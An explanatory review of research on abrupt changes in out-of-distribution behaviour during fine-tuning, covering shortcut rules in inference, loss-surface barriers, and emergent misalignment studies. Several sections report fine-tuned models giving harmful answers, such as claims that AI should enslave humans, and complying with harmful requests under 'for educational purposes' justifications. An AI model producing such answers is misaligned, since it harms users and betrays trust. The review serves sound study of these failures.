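# Sudden shifts in out-of-distribution behaviour during fine-tuning, and what the loss surface has to do with them

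## What does it mean for a model to change how it generalises partway through fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller, more specific dataset. The earlier, much larger round of training is called pretraining. A language model, for instance, is pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Pretraining sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output for any input. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and changes them a little at each step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on the new data. Engineers usually save a copy of the weights at regular intervals, and each copy is called a checkpoint.

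A model generalises when it gives good answers to inputs that were not in its training data. These inputs may be in-distribution (ID), meaning of the same kind as the fine-tuning data, or out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning systematically different from it. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) draws this distinction and points out that standard test sets in language processing measure only ID generalisation. A model changes how it generalises partway through fine-tuning if, between two checkpoints, its answers to OOD inputs start to follow a different rule while its ID score hardly moves or keeps improving. This is possible only because more than one rule fits the fine-tuning data.

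### Two rules that fit the same data

Researchers have studied this most closely in natural language inference. In this task, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. "The dog scared the cat" entails "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat". All three sentences contain "dog", "cat" and "scared", so a model that only counts shared words would wrongly answer that the premise entails the second hypothesis as well as the first.

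On ordinary test data, that model's mistake would seldom lead to a wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched MNLI, a standard training set for the task, for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of them and did not in 261. Even those 261 are weak evidence against word-counting, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" against "I care"). A model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation and keep the first.

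Finding out which rule a model follows takes examples on which the rules disagree. A collection of such examples is a diagnostic set, and the one that McCoy and colleagues built, HANS, has become the usual choice for inference. It targets three shortcuts:

- *Lexical overlap:* the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words.
- *Subsequence:* the premise entails any unbroken run of words inside it.
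- *Constituent:* the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it.

For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that every noun is a plausible subject for the verbs, which prevents a model from finding the answer by ruling out implausible sentences such as "The book read the student".

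They then trained four models on MNLI, among them BERT, a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018. All four did well on the MNLI test set. On HANS they answered "entailment" almost every time, so they scored near-perfectly where that was correct and, in most cases, below 10% where it was not. Guessing would have scored 50%, so scores that low suggest the models were consistently applying a wrong rule. BERT did not apply it equally often to all the overlap examples, though. It got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", and 0% when the subject and object were swapped. An inability to tell subject from object probably doesn't explain the 0%, because the same version of BERT does well on other grammatical tests that require it. McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data, which contain too little evidence favouring the better rule.

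### What the seed decides

When the training data do not determine which rule a model learns, the outcome depends partly on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, using the same pretrained weights and training examples but varying the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The seed set the order of the examples and the starting values of the classifier, a small new layer that turns BERT's output into a label. The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ID examples, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. On the HANS examples with subject and object swapped, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

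McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many separate low points that attract training about equally, so small chance differences determine where a run ends up. Their experiment did not test this conjecture about geometry, but later work has tried to check it with a small set of geometric tools.

### The loss surface and the line between two models

A model's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point, θ, in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss L(θ), as a function of all the weights, is called the loss surface, or loss landscape. Each dataset has its own loss surface over this space, so two models can have the same loss on MNLI but very different losses on HANS.

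Nobody can plot a surface over millions of dimensions, so researchers measure slices of it. The commonest slice is the straight line between two trained models, A and B:

θ(α) = αA + (1 − α)B, with α running from 0 to 1.

At α = 0.25, each weight is a quarter of its value in A plus three quarters of its value in B. The result is a complete network that we can run on test data like any other. It may not work well, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

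The barrier is the largest rise of the loss on this line above the level that an even slide from one model's loss to the other's would give. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, write it as

barrier(A, B) = max over α of { L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)] }.

Suppose that A has a loss of 0.30, B has 0.34, and the model halfway between them has 0.50. The average of A's and B's losses is 0.32, so the barrier at the halfway point is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18. Strictly, one should also check every other point on the line for a larger gap, but the midpoint is usually enough. Entezari and colleagues found that the midpoint value was within 0.0001 of the true maximum in their networks, and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) also puts the peak near the middle.

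Barrier figures from different papers are not always comparable. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, use error rates instead of losses and subtract the plain average of the two endpoints, whatever the value of α. This makes no difference at the midpoint, but it can elsewhere. For example, a curve that climbs evenly from 0.30 to 0.34 has a barrier of 0.02 by their formula and zero by the one above. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, measure from the worse endpoint, which lowers the barrier in the earlier example from 0.18 to 0.16. Barrier figures also depend on whether the loss comes from training data or held-out data.

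Two models have linear mode connectivity (LMC) when the barrier between them is close to zero. The threshold is a convention. Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 evenly spaced points on the line between each pair of models and counted a rise in error of less than 2% as no barrier. They trained pairs of image classifiers from the same starting weights, varying only the order and random alteration of the training images. For all but the smallest network, pairs trained separately from the very start ended up with a barrier so high that the models on the line between them did no better than guessing. Pairs ended up connected if they shared enough of the early training, which was about 3% of the total for a small network on small images and 20% for ResNet-50, a larger network, on the ImageNet photograph collection.

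Fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model share all of pretraining, so one would expect them to be connected as well, and for image models they are. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned an ImageNet model twice on the same new task, such as reading chest X-rays, and found no barrier between the two results. They did find barriers between networks trained on those tasks from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. Song and Zheng treat connection after shared pretraining as the normal case for large language models too. However, shared pretraining does not guarantee connection, since Juneja and colleagues found large barriers between some pairs of fine-tuned text classifiers.

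A basin here means a low-loss region with no barrier on the straight line between any two models in it. Neyshabur and colleagues complain that the literature often uses the word loosely for any area of low loss. They define a basin as a convex set of weights (one that contains the whole line between any two of its points) over which the loss is nearly constant and outside which it rises. Juneja and colleagues let the loss vary within a basin, provided that the loss of a weighted average of models never exceeds the weighted average of their losses by more than a small amount ε. They measure departures from this condition with the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the line between two models.

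A barrier shows only that loss rises along the straight line between two networks, not that each sits in a "basin" with walls on all sides. Curved paths of low loss can link independently trained networks even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them, so *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) calls the picture of isolated basins incomplete. Training does not follow a straight line either, so a barrier between an early and a late checkpoint would not by itself mean that the run had passed through a region of high loss.

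Some barriers arise only from the order of the neurons. If two hidden neurons in a layer swap places along with all their connections, the network computes the same thing as before, but its weights are at a different point, and the line from the old point to the new one may cross a barrier. Entezari and colleagues conjecture that most barriers between separately trained networks would vanish if one first matched up their neurons. Neuron order is less likely to explain a barrier between models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, because they inherit its order, so such a barrier is some evidence that the models work differently inside. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, accept that reading but add that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee that the mechanisms are the same.

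### Three comparisons that people run together

A claim that generalisation "shifts" may rest on any of three designs, and they do not support the same conclusions.

The most direct of the three designs follows one run through its successive checkpoints, and it is the only one that shows a change partway through fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used it in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* to study emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task such as writing insecure code. They saved a checkpoint every five steps in a run of about 40 and tested each one.

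If the finished models from several runs that differ only in seed, such as the 100 BERTs, vary widely in OOD behaviour, then the data and the pretrained weights together do not determine that behaviour. Comparing finished models does not show when the runs diverged, or whether they did so gradually or in one jump. Finding out would require saved checkpoints from many seeds.

Researchers can also repeat the same fine-tuning from different pretraining checkpoints. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* with OLMo3, a language model with published intermediate checkpoints. The same training on insecure code made the model more misaligned when it started from some checkpoints and slightly safer when it started from others. An abrupt change across such a series happens over the course of pretraining, and behaviour may still have changed smoothly within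 every fine-tuning run.

### How sudden is "sudden"?

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely we can time a change. If the copy saved at step 10 behaves well and the copy saved at step 15 does not, the change may have taken one step or all five, an eighth of a 40-step run. The gaps are far wider in pretraining, where some of the sharpest swings that Wen and colleagues report lie between checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart (a token is a word or a piece of one). When they trained one of these checkpoints for a single extra step, its answers barely changed, even at a high learning rate, so a swing that looks instantaneous on their plots probably builds up over many steps.

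The choice of measure can also make a change look more sudden. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model rates highest, so a right answer becomes a wrong one when its probability slips from 0.52 to 0.48. Diagnostic sets are likely to exaggerate this, because the 1,000 examples from one HANS template differ only in their vocabulary and may all switch at nearly the same time. Plotting the probability or the loss is a partial check. According to Barez and colleagues, some reported jumps disappear under a continuous measure, but others remain. Averaging over seeds has the opposite effect. If ten runs each jump at a different step, their average changes gradually.

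Many papers call these changes "phase transitions". In physics, a phase transition is a point at which some property of a very large system, or its rate of change, becomes discontinuous. Papers on neural networks use the term more loosely. Barez and colleagues use it for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal representation, without assuming that the two shift together or that either does so discontinuously. Their example is grokking, in which test accuracy rises abruptly long after training accuracy has become perfect. In small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the internal circuit that produces the correct answers grows gradually while test accuracy is on a plateau, and test accuracy jumps only at the end of it.

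## Which fine-tuning runs have been seen to shift, and how sharply?

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied change of this kind. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported it in February 2025, and describe the experiment again in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every sample answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said that AI should enslave humans.

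Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not only the code. The original data fit two rules, "write flawed code" and "harm the user", and GPT-4o seems to have partly learnt the second, broader rule.

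### Insecure code, step by step

The GPT-4o experiment compared only finished models. To find when the change happened during training, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba, on secure and on insecure code with five seeds. They tested checkpoints every 10 steps for about 300 steps. They judged sampled answers and also recorded a continuous measure, the log-probability that the model assigned to a misaligned answer.

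The log-probabilities moved quickly at first in both the insecure-code and secure-code groups, so this early movement had little to do with the security flaws. After about 40 steps, the log-probability of misaligned answers kept rising steadily in the insecure-code group but levelled off or fell in the secure-code group. There appears to be no jump in either. The rate of misaligned answers in the samples is weaker evidence because it was never high. Betley and colleagues' plot of it only goes up to 8%.

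The two groups already differed before step 40 in how often they wrote insecure code, and that skill kept improving afterwards. Betley and colleagues therefore doubt that stopping training early would be a simple fix.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on a larger set of models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They fine-tuned the open models on insecure and on secure code, with two seeds, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each run passed once through 5,400 examples in 43 steps, with a batch size of 128.

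Schreiber and Goldstein test each model on 240 unfinished sentences, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. They count a run as misaligned if its average score is significantly below that of the matching run on secure code. The comparison matters because any fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

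GPT-4o became misaligned again. Its alignment score, put on a percentage scale, was 77.0% after insecure code and 90.4% after secure code. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds. Three more did so with one seed, six did not, and one had usable results for a single seed. These are the seven misaligned runs:

| Model | Seed | Final gap in score | Last checkpoint without a significant gap | Share of the task learnt by then |
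|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | step 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | step 28 | 87.2% |

The clearest case is DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, whose gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. On average, the seven runs had learnt 93% of the task before a lasting gap appeared, which is why Schreiber and Goldstein describe misalignment as a product of overtraining that "emerges late". That is late relative to learning the task, but step 8 is less than a fifth of the way through the DeepSeek run. The timing also depends on the seed, since Qwen3-235B shifted at step 12 with one seed and at step 24 with the other.

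If a model learns the task before its broader behaviour shifts, training can be stopped in between. In five of the seven runs, the last checkpoint without a significant gap kept at least 90% of the task skill. The other two kept 87% and 75%, and they look more like the Qwen coding model, which was still learning the task when it began to change. Early stopping may also sacrifice more than the task score suggests, since Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

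OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not look for an earlier point at which to stop training. Instead, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to 3% of the default. The gap between insecure and secure code shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of the task skill. This helps anyone who has to fine-tune through such a service, but it shows little about how sharp the shift is, because with smaller steps the weights may not have moved far enough for the behaviour to change.

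### Different behaviours shift at different times

Schreiber and Goldstein also gave their models TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs, while scores on the alignment test fell significantly in seven. In 11 of the 13, training could be stopped before truthfulness fell, with 99% of the task learnt on average. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learnt much of the task. One of these was the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run in the table. It became less truthful by about step 3, with 6% of the task learnt, but showed no lasting gap on the alignment test until after step 36. A single run can therefore have several onsets, and there may be no single moment when the model changed.

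When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. For 11 of them, the last checkpoint without a significant gap came within the first four steps, and the twelfth had no such checkpoint. On average, 39% of the eventual drop in training loss had happened by then. The 93% for code measures insecure code written, not loss, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but the difference is probably real. The medical runs also hardly test OOD behaviour, because sentences about harm and safety are much closer to reckless medical advice than to insecure code.

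In the workshop study *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) took much finer measurements. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on medical and on mathematical data, each in a clean, a mildly flawed and a strongly flawed version. They tested each of the six runs every two steps, for 210 to 281 checkpoints. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making things up) and for intent to harm. Each score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, which makes it smoother than a yes-or-no verdict.

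In the medical runs, the hallucination score rose sharply from step 2 and peaked at about 95. Malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, and by step 20 the malice score was 31 on the mildly flawed data and 47 on the strongly flawed data. In the runs on flawed mathematics, the hallucination score rose above 60 but the malice score stayed close to zero. The clean runs stayed near zero throughout.

Park and colleagues propose hallucination as an early warning of malice, with a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints. Hallucination does seem to come before malice for medicine, but the reported lead does not fit their other numbers. At two steps per checkpoint, 18 checkpoints is 36 steps, and malice had set in by step 16. The lead seems to be nearer seven checkpoints when measured between the first appearance of each. Each condition had only one run, and all the data come from one small model. The abstract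 of *Emergent Misalignment* says misalignment evolves gradually, but a climb to 31 or 47 points within about six steps is steep for a run of several hundred steps.

### How much of the sharpness comes from the measurement?

The seven onsets in the table depend on a significance test. Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if the gap between the insecure and secure runs has a p-value of at least 0.05, which can happen because the gap is small or because the scores are noisy. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100 finished with a gap of 1.34 points and a p-value of 0.205, so it does not count as misaligned, while Qwen3-235B does, with a smaller gap of 1.02. A gap of more than a point could also fail to reach significance at step 8, and a gap that widened evenly from the start would still produce a last "safe" checkpoint partway through.

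A second experiment suggests that at least one model, Qwen3-235B, had changed before neutral sentences could reveal the change. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped versions of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that encouraged bad behaviour, for example by calling the model evil. On the malicious, "evil" and insecure-code prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the version trained on secure code. By contrast, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 45% misaligned answers on the "evil" prompt, closer to the 36% after secure-code training than to the 74% after full training.

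The checkpoints are also widely spaced, at every five steps or perhaps every four, since the onsets in the table are all multiples of four. The plot for DeepSeek-V3.1 shows the gap itself bending, which is better evidence than a p-value, but at most two saved checkpoints can lie on the flat part before the bend. In the run that was safe until step 36, the evidence for "late emergence" comes only from the last one or two checkpoints.

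It is also hard to know how typical any of these onsets is with only two seeds per model. Schreiber and Goldstein find that larger models are more prone to misalignment (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models), but they say this may be due to the two largest. Wen and colleagues' results with different OLMo3 checkpoints are another reason to doubt that size alone explains the differences between models.

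A different judge might put an onset at a different step. Schreiber and Goldstein had a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, score 100 of the completions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had judged. The two judges reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the usual minimum is 0.667. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost perfectly consistent when it scored the same completions again. The sample of 100 isn't enough to tell whether changing the judge would move an onset, because it mixes models that became misaligned with models that did not. Both judges gave the insecure-code completions in the sample the higher average score.

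According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of eight separate behaviours, a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions. With such a rate, a loss of ability can also look like a change of behaviour. This may partly explain the results of Park and colleagues' medical runs, since the coherence of the answers in their malice test fell by 25%.

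In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a confounder that is easier to overlook. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the cycle with the two datasets swapped. For each checkpoint they tested, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had a language model judge them.

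The first round of risky advice produced a large spike in misaligned answers. The safe advice then removed it within 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues rewrote them to a similar length, the model became misaligned again after realignment. They concluded that response length explained most of the apparently rapid recovery, so the first experiment had partly measured a change in the style of the answers.

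Rao and colleagues also looked for a matching change in the weights. In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues had reported a "phase transition" in a similar setting, a point where the added LoRA weights abruptly change direction. To find such points, Rao and colleagues measured the displacements from the weights at each step to the weights five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine similarity between the two displacements is −1 if training is moving in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back on itself. The similarity spiked at about step 200 of the first round, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. The later rounds had many peaks and troughs whether the model was getting better or worse. This is one model with one main dataset, so the result does not refute the earlier report, but it does mean that looking for changes of direction in the weights is no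 substitute for testing behaviour.

### Shifts in accuracy

Accuracy on OOD test sets needs no judge of character, and researchers have followed it for longer. The usual finding for image classifiers is that OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy in a very regular way. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, looked for models that depart from this pattern. They used a quantity called effective robustness:

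ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

Here acc_in and acc_out are the ID and OOD accuracy of the model f, and β is the OOD accuracy predicted from its ID accuracy. β comes from a line fitted through the results of many ordinary models, after rescaling each accuracy α to log(α/(1 − α)). If models with 80% ID accuracy usually get 68% on the OOD set, a model with 80% ID accuracy and 72% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 4 points.

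Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and tested them after every epoch, or full pass through the data. Effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning, then gradually fell. By the end it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, but some remained on two harder test sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Models trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

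During the decline, ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising, but the models lost their advantage in OOD accuracy over ordinary models with the same ID accuracy. When that advantage was at its peak, the models correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong, which suggests that they were classifying images in a different way. If so, the decline was a slow change in how the models generalised, and a plot of OOD accuracy alone would not show it. Learning rate, loss function and optimiser made little difference to the decline. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise reports only a slight decline in OOD robustness after convergence, with a similar decline in ID accuracy, probably through ordinary overfitting.

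OOD accuracy can fall while ID accuracy rises. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined small language models to networks pretrained on DNA, RNA or protein data. In the DNA task, the model works out how a genetic variant leads to a disease, and the OOD examples come from molecular networks absent from the training data. For the smaller model, ID accuracy rose from about 0.68 after one epoch to 0.90 after 16. OOD accuracy peaked at about 0.73 after two to four epochs and had fallen back to 0.68 after 32.

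The RNA task is to pick a drug target for a disease, with one childhood liver cancer held out as the OOD case. OOD accuracy on this task fell by about 18 percentage points from its peak. As on the RNA task, the OOD score on proteins peaked before the ID score. When Fesser and colleagues trained the protein models on more data for a single epoch, the OOD score levelled off without falling, so repeating the same examples is a likely cause of the decline.

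They describe the RNA decline as roughly steady. But they measured at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 epochs, so the last interval covers half of the longest run and could hide a sudden drop. They also describe the points as families of models trained for different numbers of epochs, so these may be separate runs rather than checkpoints of one run. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models moved from biological reasoning to a shortcut, because they scored only final answers.

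The steepest change in accuracy comes from a study that set out to defend fine-tuning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model without chat training, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning. The run lasted eight epochs, or 640 steps, and they repeated it with three seeds. The averages for code and science (OOD) and mathematics (ID) were as follows:

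| Step | Code | Science | Mathematics | Average length of answers on code (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 41.8% | 77.8% | 800 |
| 10 | 38.0% | 42.1% | 79.3% | 900 |
| 20 | 15.5% | 29.3% | 68.2% | 14,700 |
| 40 | 38.6% | 40.3% | 88.1% | 21,400 |
| 80 | 42.0% | 46.1% | 90.6% | 18,800 |
| 640 | 54.5% | 63.4% | 95.3% | 12,600 |

During fine-tuning on mathematics, accuracy on code fell by more than half between steps 10 and 20. The standard deviation between seeds at step 20 was only 0.6 points, so the drop was not specific to one run. Accuracy had recovered by step 40, but the benefit still looked small at step 80, after a full epoch. It ended far above where it began. Anyone who tested the model only at step 20 would have concluded that training on mathematics severely harms programming ability.

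Ren and colleagues explain the dip by suggesting that the model learns to match the length of the sample reasoning before it learns to use that length, so it makes unproductive attempts. In one example from step 40, the model used up its token limit without reaching an answer. Unfinished answers probably account for part of the dip, but they can't explain all of it, because answers on code were even longer at step 40, when accuracy had already recovered.

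The dip also does not quite fit the definition of an OOD shift, because it affected the mathematics set in the table as well, though accuracy on a harder mathematics test, AIME 2024, rose from 13.7% to 24.3% over the same ten steps. When Ren and colleagues trained on code instead, the code score halved between steps 20 and 40, while the mathematics score, now OOD, was already recovering. The dip seems better described as a temporary disruption that affects different tasks at different times than as a switch to a rule that works only on the training data.

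The pattern recurred in a Granite model from IBM, less cleanly in a Gemma model from Google, and hardly at all in the smallest Qwen model, which never recovered much. A late fall in OOD accuracy like the one in biology appeared only when training ran for 16 epochs without lowering the learning rate, and was clearest when the rate was doubled. One behaviour did get worse under the ordinary schedule, in that the models complied with more harmful requests, often after producing a justification such as "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests after training, up from 6.3% before.

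### Abrupt, gradual and undecided cases

Here, a change counts as abrupt if most of it happens between two measurements no more than a few per cent of the run apart. Ren and colleagues' dip is abrupt by this definition because it took only 10 of 640 steps. It also recurred with every seed. Malicious answers rose about as fast in Park and colleagues' medical runs, but that result needs repeating with more seeds and a check on coherence.

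The gradual cases are the steady rise of misaligned log-probabilities in the Qwen coding model and the fading of effective robustness in image models. Both were measured often enough to show that the change was gradual, and both were measured with a quantity that can change by small amounts. This may help explain why Betley and colleagues found a smooth rise in log-probabilities, though Park and colleagues' score could also vary fairly smoothly and still rose sharply.

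Most of the remaining cases are undecided. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the most likely to be abrupt, since both seeds have the same last safe checkpoint and the plotted gap bends sharply. Saving a checkpoint at every step between 4 and 16 would probably show whether it is. For the other misaligned runs in that study, the evidence is that they crossed a significance threshold, which could happen with either a gradual or an abrupt shift. The biology measurements are too widely spaced to classify. The instant realignment in *An Emergent Mirage* was fast, but it may have had little to do with alignment.

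Both abrupt cases occur in the first 4% of their runs, when the model is still adjusting to the format and style of new data. None of these studies firmly establishes the late jump after a long stable stretch that a comparison with grokking would suggest. The closest candidates are the runs in Schreiber and Goldstein's table that stayed "safe" until step 28 or later, but those have only a few checkpoints after the supposed jump.

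## How can out-of-distribution accuracy swing while the training loss stays steady?

The training loss depends only on a model's answers to the training examples, so a model can move between two rules that agree on those examples without changing the loss. In most of the fine-tuning runs described so far, it was unclear exactly which rules were involved. Small models trained from scratch on artificial data allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter chooses the rules.

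### Two rules for forming a question

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into yes-or-no questions. English does this by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce that question: the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. But for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

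Both rules give the right answer to every question in the training data and the ID test set, but only the hierarchical rule does so in the OOD set. A model that always follows the hierarchical rule therefore scores 100% there, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

Qin and colleagues trained each model for 300,000 steps, with 50 seeds, and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Every run reached 100% accuracy on the ID test set and had almost the same smooth training loss curve. On the original version of the data, every run scored 0% on the OOD set around the time the training loss levelled off, so the models had learnt the linear rule first. After that, some runs moved to the hierarchical rule, but many swung between high and low OOD accuracy, and for some seeds the swings continued even as the learning rate fell.

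To compare runs, Qin and colleagues use total variation, the average size of the change in OOD accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) × Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

Here Acc_t is the OOD accuracy at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of changes in the sum. If five checkpoints have accuracies of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the four absolute changes are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the total variation is 3/4 = 0.75.

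Total variation is high for runs that go back and forth, but it doesn't distinguish a sudden shift from a gradual one. Accuracies of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 give 0.25, and so do 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Over the about 150 checkpoints of a full run, a single jump from 0 to 1 adds less than 0.007, so a run in which the model suddenly changed its rule once would count as stable.

Subject to that reservation, stable runs ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy in all five data mixtures that Qin and colleagues used for training. This doesn't follow from the definition of "stable", because a run could in principle have settled at 50%. The more a run oscillated, the further its final accuracy tended to be from both extremes.

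### Two rules inside one network

The training loss can stay the same while the balance between the two rules shifts. Suppose a network scores each possible first word by adding up the support from both rules. On a training question, both rules support "does", which gets 6 points from the linear rule and 4 from the hierarchical rule, for a total of 10. On the sentence about the unicorn who doesn't sing, "doesn't" gets 6 points and "does" gets 4, so the answer is wrong. If the linear rule's support then falls to 4.9 and the hierarchical rule's rises to 5.1, "does" still gets 10 points on the training question and the loss there is unchanged, but the answer to the OOD sentence is now right. If the balance is similar for all OOD sentences, accuracy will go from 0% to 100% within a small range of weights.

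Real networks may not add up their rules so neatly, but there is evidence that they contain both. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) removed attention heads from models trained on the same kind of task. Depending on which heads they removed, the remaining subnetwork followed either the linear rule or the hierarchical rule. The two subnetworks coexisted during training, even when the whole model behaved more like one of them. When they added training examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, the separate subnetworks disappeared, so both seem to persist because the original data fit both rules.

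A leftover rule can even govern OOD answers when it has no visible effect on ID answers. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small classifiers on strings of brackets. The training data fit two rules: the string has equally many opening and closing brackets, or the brackets are properly nested. The string "())(" satisfies the first rule but breaks the second. All the models reached at least 99% ID accuracy, and most followed one of the two rules on OOD strings. A third group classified OOD strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have classified ID strings that way, because that shortcut gets half of the negative examples wrong.

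Li and colleagues suggest that these models learnt the shortcut early and later suppressed it only on ID inputs. In support of this, some models that ended up counting brackets had periods when their OOD accuracy matched the shortcut's, even though their ID accuracy was already above 99%. The third group contained only one-layer models trained without weight decay, which is commonly used and shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

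The most direct measurement of a changing balance comes from pretraining. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a language model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tracked how it continued "Sue cried because". By step 925 it correctly preferred "she" to "he" in 94% of such cases. By step 3,500 it scored close to zero, although the training data had not changed and the loss curve did not show the reversal. It still continued "Tom cried because" correctly, so it had kept the grammatical construction and lost only the link between the name and the pronoun.

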